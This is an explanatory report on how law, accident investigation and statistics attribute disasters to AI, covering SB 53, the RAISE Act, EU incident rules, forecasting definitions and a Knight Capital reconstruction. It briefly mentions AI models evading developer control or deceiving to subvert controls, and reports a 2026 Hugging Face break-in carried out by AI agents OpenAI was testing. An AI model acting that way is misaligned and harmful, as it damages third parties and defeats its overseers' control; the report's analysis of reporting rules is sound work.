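# Deciding whether AI caused a disaster: legal, engineering and statistical standards of attribution

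## What it means to say that AI caused a disaster

Attribution is a finding that a named factor caused an event, or a stated part of it. Courts, accident investigators and scientists made such findings about drugs, fires and aircraft long before they were asked to make them about automated systems. An automated system here means software that acts without a human approving each step, whether or not it learns from data. Such a system rarely acts alone, since a developer builds it, an operator deploys and supervises it, and the outcome also depends on conditions such as the state of a market, the training of a crew or an ethnic conflict already under way. After a disaster, someone has to decide how much of the harm came from the system and how much from these other factors.

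### Four questions that people run together

Someone who says "the AI did it" may be answering any of four questions: whether the system caused the harm, who is to blame, who must pay, and what should change. Answering one does not settle the others. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable heart attack and crashes has caused the crash but deserves no blame for it. The legal philosopher John Gardner points out in *Causation in the Law* that an employer can be held responsible for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it, and that the law sometimes holds people responsible for what their animal or machine did, whatever their own part. A company could therefore owe damages for what its software did even if nothing the company did made a difference to the outcome.

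What should change after a disaster is another separate question. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents, has a category called "other factor that increased risk". According to ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, it covers hazards that probably played no part in the accident, as well as hazards whose role can't be determined from the evidence. Investigators report them because they may contribute to a future accident.

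People do not always keep these questions apart. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which participants judged causality, blame, foreseeability and what would have happened otherwise in cases where AI was involved in a harmful outcome. In the baseline scenario, they rated the AI higher on all four. Those ratings may be sensible for that scenario, or they may all reflect a single overall impression.

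### One event or a general tendency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) separates token causation, which concerns particular events ("The drought caused the famine"), from type causation, which concerns kinds of events or behavior ("Drowsy driving causes crashes"). Lawyers call these specific and general causation, and a claimant may have to prove both. According to *Causality and Association* (2007), the court in a poisoning case asks whether the substance can cause the disease at the dose the claimant received, and then whether it caused this claimant's disease.

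A lawsuit over the cholesterol drug Lipitor shows the two stages, general and specific causation. More than three thousand women sued its maker, Pfizer, saying the drug had given them diabetes. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) reports that the court found general causation unproven at doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams and arguable at 80. The court also found specific causation unproven for the two women whose cases served as tests.

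Dawid and Musio use one of these women, Juanita, to explain why the second stage is harder. Before she takes the drug, a statistician can estimate her chance of diabetes with and without it by studying two groups of similar patients. Once she has taken the drug and developed diabetes, both events are known, and the remaining question is whether the drug caused the diabetes. Nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the drug, which is called a counterfactual. Dawid and Musio argue that explaining an individual case requires counterfactuals, although studying a drug's general effects does not, and that more data usually narrows the resulting ambiguity without removing it.

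A software system's general effects are not enough to determine whether it caused a particular event. An automatic braking system that prevents far more collisions than it causes may still have caused a given collision. Good evidence that a recommendation algorithm tends to promote hateful posts does not show whether it brought about a particular massacre.

### The but-for test and its many answers

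For a single event, the usual starting point is the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. For example, suppose a driver doing 50 miles an hour in a 30 zone hits a man crossing the road. The speeding was a but-for cause of his injury if a car at 30 would have stopped in time, but not if he stepped out so late that a car at 30 would have injured him just as badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, and says it appeals because we care whether a person's act made a difference to the outcome.

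The test gives wrong answers in some special cases. If two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same moment, neither is necessary, so neither counts as a cause under the test. A more common problem is that too many things pass. The man would also have escaped injury if he had stayed at home, if a parked van had not hidden him, if the city had built a crossing there, or if nobody had ever made the car. Almost every disaster has a list of causes like this, most of them irrelevant to anyone studying it.

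Naming "the" cause of a disaster means choosing among several, and people with different concerns choose differently. In *Causal Contextualism*, the philosopher Schaffer describes an engineer who attributes an accident to poor road conditions and a detective who attributes it to the drunk driver. He also borrows an example from the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, in which a peasant attributes a famine to drought while a world food authority attributes it to the government's failure to build up reserves. John Stuart Mill thought such selection was "capricious" and had no scientific basis.

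Philosophers still disagree about whether the engineer and the detective can both be right. Some hold that every but-for factor is equally a cause, and that people single one out only because it is worth mentioning in that conversation. Schaffer replies that whether a causal claim is true depends on the context. Investigators don't need to settle this dispute. On either view, showing that software passes the but-for test is not enough to justify a headline that names the software alone.

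With AI, the list of possible causes depends partly on how one chooses to divide the system. When the 2026 experiments split the AI into a language model and the agentic tool that used it, participants judged the tool to be more of a cause than the model. Courts narrow the list with a second test, proximate cause, which requires a cause to be connected closely enough to the harm for whoever produced it to be held responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this test has no definition as precise as that of the first.

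### Compared with what?

"Without it" is also imprecise, because it doesn't specify what would have happened instead. Schaffer discusses a railroad switch with three settings. One sends the train down a broken track to disaster, one sends it slowly to the station, and one sends it there fast. Someone sets the switch to the slow track and the passengers arrive. The setting caused them to arrive if the alternative was the broken track. If the alternative was the fast track, they would have arrived anyway, and the setting only made them late.

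Whether an automated system caused harm depends on the baseline, the alternative it is compared with, and several baselines are usually available. Suppose an automated truck takes two seconds to react to a stopped car and hits it. A correctly working version would have reacted in half a second and stopped in time. A tired human driver would have taken two and a half seconds and hit the car harder. The system caused the crash if the baseline is the working version or a road without the truck. If the baseline is the tired driver, the system did not cause the crash and made it less severe.

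The choice of baseline depends on what the finding is for. Negligence law normally compares the defendant with someone who does the same thing carefully, so a speeding driver is liable only if the accident would not have happened at the legal speed. The economist Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, objects that this can be hard to prove, and that negligent people who escape liability have less reason to take care. He proposes asking whether the harm would have happened if the negligent driver had not been driving at all. That is much easier to show, but it makes negligent drivers pay for some accidents that careful driving would not have prevented. A regulator deciding whether automated trucks should replace human drivers has good reason to compare the trucks with actual human drivers, who are sometimes tired.

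Schaffer's solution is to include the alternatives in the causal claim, so that it says one event rather than another caused one outcome rather than another. The comparison between outcomes matters too, because software may have no effect on whether a market falls but a large effect on how far it falls. In that case the software is an amplifier, which makes the harm larger or faster once something else, the trigger, has started it.

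### Courts, investigators and statisticians

Courts decide who is legally responsible for a harm that has already happened. In civil claims, the usual standard is the balance of probabilities, which judges now often express as more than 50%. In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, UK Supreme Court justice Leggatt (2023) argues for this threshold on the grounds that the claimant has a right to the money if the claim is true and the defendant has a right to keep it if the claim is false, so both should bear the risk of error equally. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one.

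The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets the international rules for air accident investigations in a document called Annex 13. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* gives the sole objective of these investigations as preventing future accidents, not assigning blame or liability. Investigators therefore ask what must change, and they look for contributing factors rather than a single cause. A contributing factor is an act, omission or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

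Countries differ in how sure investigators must be. In Australia a factor counts if the accident would "probably" not have happened without it, and ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) sets "probably" at more than 66%. This is stricter than the standard in a civil court, but only for factors close to the accident. The bureau assesses each link in the chain separately, so a remote factor qualifies if it probably produced another contributing factor, even if its connection to the accident itself is weaker. If two independent links each have a probability of 70%, the probability of the whole chain is only 49%. Leggatt describes an English judge, Mostyn, who declined to assess links separately in a case about a baby's oxygen supply. For illustration, Mostyn put the chance that someone had turned off the tap at 55%, and the chance that, if so, it was a nurse's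 mistake at 60%. The combined chance is 33%, too low for a finding against the nurse. The ATSB accepts weaker chains because they lead investigators to hazards far from the accident, which are often most worth fixing.

Statisticians measure how much a factor changed the probability of a harm. They commonly use relative risk, which is the probability of the harm with the factor divided by the probability without it. Climate scientists apply this idea to single disasters. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the field's ultimate challenge as estimating how much climate change affected one event's magnitude or probability. Some studies attempt that, but most look at a whole class of similar events. The purpose is often practical. For example, a flooded town deciding whether to rebuild needs to know if such floods have become more likely. A later National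 Academies assessment, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), found that better methods had raised confidence in the results for some types of weather.

A relative risk carries no fixed standard of proof, and scientists tend to set a high one. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) argues that scientists require more proof than the courts that use their evidence. Lloyd and colleagues want the UN's climate panel to use the category "more likely than not" more often, which matches the usual civil standard. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that a crash would not have happened without a software fault, a civil court can find that the fault caused the crash. The Australian bureau would not list the fault as contributing directly, and many scientists would want more data before saying anything.

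### Four disasters, and how much AI was in them

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Many firms' trading programs were reacting to one another in an already volatile market, so it is hard to say what any one program contributed.

On August 1, 2012, an order router at the US brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. A botched software update had left obsolete code on one of the firm's servers.

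Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings. The dispute over causes covered Boeing's design, the regulator's approval, maintenance and the crews' actions.

Critics say Facebook's recommendation algorithms spread posts that incited ethnic violence in Myanmar and later in Ethiopia. Both conflicts had roots older than Facebook, so the argument is largely about how much the algorithms added to the violence.

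MCAS was automatic trim software that followed fixed rules, and Knight's router executed instructions that programmers had written. Neither used machine learning, whereas Facebook's algorithms learned from data. Catalogs of AI failures sometimes include systems without machine learning. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists the MCAS crashes as Incident 3.

Users of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, discussed this difficulty in 2021. A user named CharlesD had asked *What could small scale disasters from AI look like* while drafting a forecast of whether an event "precipitated by AI" would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage by 2032. Another user, Anon User, asked how much AI a system like MCAS would need before a similar tragedy counted. CharlesD had found one source that did not class MCAS as AI, but noted that it gave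 little argument. CharlesD did not feel well placed to judge.

Anon User then argued, more usefully, that although MCAS was not AI, a future system like it might include a weak AI component, and the forecast should separate two ways such a system could kill people. In the first, the situation calls for a trustworthy AI and the AI unexpectedly proves untrustworthy. In the second, the AI performs reasonably well, but people have built it into a larger system that uses it badly. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *A real life example of an aligned system killing hundreds*, made the related point that one could easily imagine MCAS built with a neural network.

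If someone had built it that way, much of the causal inquiry would have stayed the same. Investigators would still have asked why the software relied on a bad reading, what the pilots knew about it and who approved the design. Cases without machine learning are good evidence on those questions, which concern how developers, operators and conditions interact with software that acts by itself. They are much less useful for Anon User's first kind of failure. Engineers could read the rules in MCAS and in Knight's router and work out why each acted as it did. A learned system's behavior comes from training, often with no readable rule behind it, and some such systems give different responses to the same situation. Deciding whether the system itself was at fault, or only its use, therefore takes evidence that investigators in the Boeing and Knight cases did not have to collect.

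## Choosing a definition: tests already used by laws, regulators and forecasters

Legislatures and forecasters have had to define an AI disaster in advance, so that people can later tell whether a company must report an event or whether a forecast came true. Their definitions combine a causal test with other requirements, such as a minimum amount of damage or a list of things the AI must have done. These other requirements often settle a case before anyone has to decide what caused the event.

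### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 to regulate developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident.

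The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The act does not define "materially contribute", so it leaves open how large a contribution has to be. In ordinary use, the phrase is wider than the but-for test because it covers both of the fires that reach a house together. It is also narrower, because a factor can be necessary and still too minor to count as material.

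The list of conduct narrows the definition more. Suppose a frontier model runs a city's traffic lights without supervision, misjudges a junction and causes a pile-up that kills 60 people. Its contribution is plainly material, but it has not helped with a weapon, attacked a computer or escaped anyone's control. Murder is also on the list, but it normally requires an intention to kill or a similar state of mind, and the act has no rule for deciding whether software had one. A large accident caused by a simple malfunction therefore probably falls outside the definition.

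SB 53 also excludes some harms. One exclusion covers harm from information a model provides, if the public could get that information in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This exclusion applies even if the attacker would never have found the other source, so it can exclude harms that would not have happened without the model. It is therefore broader than a but-for test whose baseline is a world where the attacker has to search elsewhere. Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. A third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute, which adds little to the main test.

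Lost share value does not count as property damage under the act. Without that rule, a one-day fall in a big company's share price could pass the $1 billion threshold. A California Assembly analysis summarizes an earlier draft that set the threshold for people harmed at more than 100 and referred to damage to "rights in money or property". The final act refers only to property, tangible or intangible.

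When a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, the event becomes a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Some other events count as critical safety incidents with much less harm. A developer must report losing control of a frontier model if this causes even one injury. It must also report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed, unless this happened in a test designed to produce such behavior.

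The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much the thresholds matter. AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the attack by themselves. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the case to argue for better rules on sharing information. SB 53's list includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but no one reported any deaths or damage close to $1 billion. The most likely ground for a duty to report is therefore the deception category, which depends on how the agents treated OpenAI's controls rather than on what they did to Hugging Face.

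Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to report an incident and failing to follow the company's own published safety framework. Wrongly reporting an incident does not by itself make a company liable for damages, so a loose causal test is easier to defend under the act than in a lawsuit over the harm itself.

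### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53, in 2024 and set up a working group. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, SB 53 was an attempt to put that group's recommendations into law. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered "critical harm" that a model had "caused or materially enabled". The words "materially enabled" matter most when a person misuses a model. If someone killed people with a weapon built by following a model's instructions, a developer could argue that the person's own choice, not the model, caused the deaths, but it would be much harder to deny that the model enabled them.

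SB 1047 was also broader in most other respects. Its financial threshold was $500 million, and it referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. It covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in which a model only supplied precise instructions, whereas the cyberattack clause in SB 53 requires the model to act without meaningful oversight. It allowed for a series of cyberattacks rather than a single incident. It also covered conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence in a human, so it might have included the traffic-light accident. A general clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

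SB 1047's exclusion for public information was also narrower than SB 53's. It applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere, so a method that only a specialist could find in an obscure journal might have counted against the developer. SB 53 would probably exclude such a method.

New York first adopted wording close to that of SB 1047 and then replaced it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally applied to harm that a developer's use, storage or release of a model had "caused or materially enabled", with thresholds of 100 people or $1 billion. If a human inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and better design, security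 or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

If a model helped a terrorist release a toxin, someone applying the original rule would have to show that the help was substantial, that this kind of misuse was a probable result of releasing the model, and that a safeguard would have made a difference. The third condition is a counterfactual about the developer's precautions, much like the one courts consider in negligence cases.

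The replacement drops this rule. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the law now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and the same exclusion for lost share value. In the toxin case, the test is now whether the risk was foreseeable and whether the developer's activities materially contributed to the harm. Nobody has to show that a safeguard would have prevented it.

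Under the enacted text, published by the New York State Senate, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The act gives victims no new right to sue. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, so a developer can report an incident and still dispute who was responsible for it.

### The OECD and European definitions

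The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, has a much wider definition, which the European Commission quotes in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which building or using at least one AI system, or a malfunction in it, "directly or indirectly leads to" injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could have caused such harm but didn't is an "AI hazard".

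The definition sets no minimum number of victims, and it does not require the AI to have malfunctioned or anyone to identify a single system at fault. If a fraudster uses a working voice generator to imitate a customer and empty a bank account, the case counts because the use of AI led to harm to property. This breadth suits a database that people search for patterns, where leaving out an important case may be worse than including a doubtful one. But it makes the definition a poor guide to which disasters AI mainly caused.

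The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to", but the harm must result from an incident or malfunction, so the development or use of AI is not enough by itself. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to at least one death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

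The act does not define "incident". The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as described in the provider's technical documentation. It gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behavior as examples, and advises against strictly separating the two terms. The voice generator did what its maker intended, so the fraud would be hard to count as either under this reading.

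### The Commission's causal test

Under the draft guidance, an incident or malfunction is a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. Suppose an AI system misses a tumor on a scan and the patient dies in March, but with a correct reading she would have died of the same tumor in June. The error is a cause under this test because without it she would not have died in March. If the harm were described only as death from the tumor, the error would not count as a cause, since she would have died of the tumor anyway.

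Describing the harm so precisely makes the test easier to satisfy, and sometimes too easy. For example, a software fault might make an automated truck swerve and break the leg of a pedestrian the truck would otherwise have killed. The leg would not have broken without the fault, so on a literal reading the fault caused harm, even though it also prevented a death. The draft has no rule for subtracting the harm prevented.

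The wording also partly settles the baseline. "Without it" refers to the incident or malfunction, not to the AI system as a whole, so the natural comparison is with the same system working properly. On this reading, the automated truck's slow reaction caused the crash in the earlier example, whatever a tired human driver would have done. It also follows that a system that performs exactly as documented will rarely count as a cause, even if a human would have done better.

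The draft does not require certainty, because it adds, in brackets, cases in which the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not to have occurred. The wording is awkward, since "more probable" suggests a chance above 50%, while "reasonably likely" could mean less. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died and within two days if critical infrastructure has suffered serious and irreversible disruption. They can send an incomplete report first, but few investigations of a fatal accident reach firm conclusions in ten days, so a low standard would make sense.

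The draft's examples of indirect causation all involve someone relying on the system's output. In one, an AI system misreads a medical image, a physician makes the wrong diagnosis as a result, and the patient comes to harm. In another, a system classifies a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The doctor's decision does not break the causal link in either case, so a provider cannot avoid the duty to report by pointing out that a human made the final choice.

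Under the next paragraph of the draft, causation should count only where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. A doctor who trusts a wrong result has made a predictable error, so the provider must report the incident. If a hospital ignores clear warnings and uses a tool for adult chest scans on newborn babies, the provider can argue that the use was unexpected.

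That argument becomes weaker each time the misuse happens. Once several hospitals have made the same mistake, the misuse is foreseeable, and an identical death may now count as caused by the system, even though the physical sequence of events is the same. The limit is a rule about which errors a provider should expect and guard against, and a study of how the patient died could not settle that. Accident investigators do not have to exclude user errors in this way, because they can list both the user's mistake and the design that made it more likely.

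### Which European rules apply, and when

The AI Act required the guidance by August 2, 2025 (European Commission, *Article 73*). The Commission published a draft late, on September 26, and took comments until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026, so the causal test could still change.

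The dates for the underlying rules have moved as well. Article 73 requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported from August 2, 2026, according to *Article 73*, a page on a website that tracks the act. The AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed most of the Chapter III obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems embedded in products. Article 73 is in a later chapter, and it is unclear how the reporting duty can work before the main rules on high-risk systems apply.

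The draft guidance also leaves out general-purpose models with systemic risk, whose providers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under a separate article. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to that office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

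### What forecasters count

Forecasters need wording that lets someone resolve a question years later, possibly after a long public argument over blame. They have chosen quite different tests.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, one question about AI disasters requires a malfunction and excludes harm from human negligence. The site's Ragnarök series, a set of questions about global catastrophes, requires a catastrophe "resulting principally from" AI. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has published forecasts about AI, requires AI to be the primary cause and decides this by considering who is at fault. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, uses a but-for test, which requires that the catastrophe would not have happened without substantial AI involvement in the year before it.

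Suppose an AI system controlling a chemical plant misreads a pressure sensor after a supervisor has switched off the alarm that would have exposed the error, and the resulting explosion kills 200 people. The explosion meets the institute's causal test because it would not have happened without the AI's error. The supervisor's mistake was also necessary, but that does not change the result. Under the Metaculus wording, the malfunction supports a yes, but the supervisor's negligence probably rules one out. Carlini's answer would depend on whether the software or the supervisor seemed more at fault.

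Judging cause by fault combines the question of what caused a disaster with the question of who was to blame, and the two are usually better kept apart. The approach has a practical advantage, since people can often agree more easily on who behaved badly than on which of two necessary factors was primary. But when software does harm, there is nearly always a developer who could have tested it better or an operator who could have watched it more closely. A strict judge could therefore find a human at fault in almost every case, and AI disasters would then be rare by definition. Metaculus's exclusion for negligence creates the same problem.

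"Principally" has a different weakness, because several factors may be about equally important. If an AI system, a reckless government and a failed safety agency were each necessary for a catastrophe, the catastrophe might not result principally from any of them. The wording works better for a catastrophe caused largely by an AI system alone, which may be what most people answering such a question have in mind.

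Forecasts that use different tests are therefore hard to compare. Someone could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance of a disaster that passes the but-for test and a 2% chance of one that counts as a malfunction without human negligence. A reader who saw only the two numbers might think the forecaster had become much less worried.

### Five tests applied to four disasters

None of this report's four main cases involved a frontier model, and two involved no machine learning, so most of the legal definitions would exclude them. The table shows whether each case would meet a definition's other conditions if the definition covered the software involved. For the two forecasting tests, it shows only whether the case fits the causal wording, regardless of any minimum size of harm.

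| Test | Flash crash | Knight Capital | 737 MAX crashes | Facebook and ethnic violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | Probably not | No |
| OECD incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the evidence |
| EU Article 3(49), with the draft guidance | Probably not | Unclear | Probably yes | Probably not |
| Metaculus malfunction question | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
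| Forecasting Research Institute | Probably yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the evidence |

The tests differ on the flash crash because only some require something to have gone wrong inside a particular program. Trading programs that reacted to one another may each have worked as designed. The OECD definition covers the use of several systems together, and anyone who sold at the bottom suffered a loss. The institute's test can also treat the programs as a group, and a fall that fast and deep would have been unlikely without them. The European and Metaculus tests require a malfunction or something like one. The market also largely recovered within half an hour, so the disruption wasn't irreversible. SB 53 excludes the lost share value.

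Knight's router clearly malfunctioned, and the loss would not have happened otherwise, so the case meets the OECD's and the institute's definitions. But the loss of just over $460 million was less than half of SB 53's threshold and would have narrowly missed SB 1047's. The botched update looks like human negligence, which counts against including the case under Metaculus's test. The result under the European draft is unclear. The draft separates a provider's system from a user's unexpected error, which is hard to do here because Knight ran the router itself. It also assesses property damage by loss of usability and purchase price, which suit a damaged machine better than a trading loss.

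Each 737 MAX crash killed far more than 50 people, and MCAS plainly contributed. SB 53 probably still excludes the crashes because it covers only certain listed conduct. A lawyer could argue that MCAS evaded its users' control by repeatedly pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts, but "evading" more naturally describes a system that escapes supervision than one that follows its programmed rules. The crashes probably fail the Metaculus test too, because MCAS responded to false readings as its designers had specified, so the error was largely theirs. The European test probably includes the crashes, unless crews or maintenance staff made mistakes of a kind that Boeing could not have expected.

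SB 53 fits the Facebook case poorly because it requires a single incident, while the violence spread over months and many places. Recommending a post is also not on its list. The OECD definition allows for a series of events and for harm to communities, but someone still has to show that the algorithms led to some of the violence. The institute's test is harder to pass because it requires evidence that the catastrophe as a whole would not have happened without the algorithms. The European causal test could be easier to pass than either. If a recommended post changed who died in an attack, or when, those deaths would not have occurred in their concrete form, even if the attackers would have killed as many people anyway. But the European definition also requires an incident or malfunction, which may be hard to show because an algorithm designed to promote engaging posts may have been working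 as intended.

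## Reconstructing the event and testing each factor: Knight Capital

Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading are unusually easy to study because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, published a step-by-step account. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss back through nine years of small decisions. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them, but they are detailed enough for a reader to consider what would have happened without each step.

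### Keeping the evidence

Before investigators can test a cause, they have to know what state the system was in when it failed, but people trying to stop a failure often change that state. At Knight, staff tried to stop the runaway orders by removing newly installed code from seven of the order router's eight servers. The new code was working properly on those seven, and the fault was on the eighth, which had never received it. An investigator without a record of the removal would have found the new code on none of the servers and might have concluded that the whole installation had failed.

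To avoid that mistake, an investigator needed to know which software version each server was running at each point in the morning, how Knight had configured it, and which orders went in and came out. The investigator also needed much older evidence, because the explanation depends on Knight's decision in 2003 to leave unused code on its servers and on a change it made to that code in 2005. A firm that kept only its recent logs could have described the morning accurately but not explained why the old code misbehaved.

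Under paragraph 6 of *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it without delay. During the investigation, the provider must not alter the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it has first informed the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* defines "altering" broadly to include software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the components involved, as well as overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

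This protects evidence only partly. The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission, so it could notify them and install a patch a minute later. The paragraph also concerns investigations that follow a report, and it is doubtful whether it would cover an emergency repair during the incident, which is what Knight's staff attempted. A firm losing millions of dollars a minute can't be expected to leave everything untouched, but it can often disconnect the system from the outside world to stop the harm without changing the software.

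A provider can preserve records only if its system creates them. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers must keep those logs for at least six months, according to the legal website activeMind.legal. That period would have covered Knight's trading records but not its 2005 code change. The AI Omnibus postponed both rules, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, but not the limit on altering evidence, so for now a provider may have to protect records that the act does not yet require it to create.

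### The chain of events

Knight's router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues until it had bought or sold the full amount. According to the SEC, one of the router's old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the router could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's sequence. After that, if Power Peg had run, it would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was complete. Knight did not notice because it did not retest code it no longer used.

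Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part in a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1, 2012. The code relied on a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, intending to delete Power Peg at the same time. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code, but would start Power Peg on servers without it.

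Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to the eighth server. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Before the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Orders meant for pre-market trading set them off from about 8:01 a.m. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on the warning.

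When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, involving more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. The SEC's press release (2013) gives the figure as 4 million orders, not trades. Anyone reconstructing the sequence from the router's logs would need to distinguish orders from trades, since one order may lead to several trades or to none.

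No automatic limit stopped the router. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Knight also had a price control, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Senior staff saw on the firm's monitoring tool that a large position was building up. The tool did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

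The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. Removing the new code from the seven good servers made things worse, because flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

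### Removing one factor at a time

The but-for test can be applied to each link by changing only that link. The SEC considered only some of the alternatives in the table. The answers for the rest follow from how the router worked.

| Factor | Change imagined | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Old code left on the servers | Knight deletes Power Peg in 2003 | No runaway orders, though the eighth server might have mishandled some customers' orders |
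| Stop function moved in 2005 | Knight retests Power Peg and repairs it | Power Peg still runs by mistake, but stops when each parent order is complete |
| Reused flag | Knight creates a new flag | Power Peg stays inactive on the eighth server |
| Missed server | The technician updates all eight | No runaway orders |
| No second check | Another technician reviews the installation | Probably no runaway orders, if the reviewer is careful |
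| Unread emails | Someone investigates before 9:30 | Possibly no runaway orders, if they find the fault in time |
| No automatic limit | The router stops when the firm reaches a set exposure | Runaway orders begin, but the loss is much smaller |
| Attempted repair | Knight leaves the seven good servers alone | Runaway orders continue on one server, and the loss is probably smaller |
| Customers' orders | No customer sends a flagged order that day | No loss on August 1, but the fault remains |

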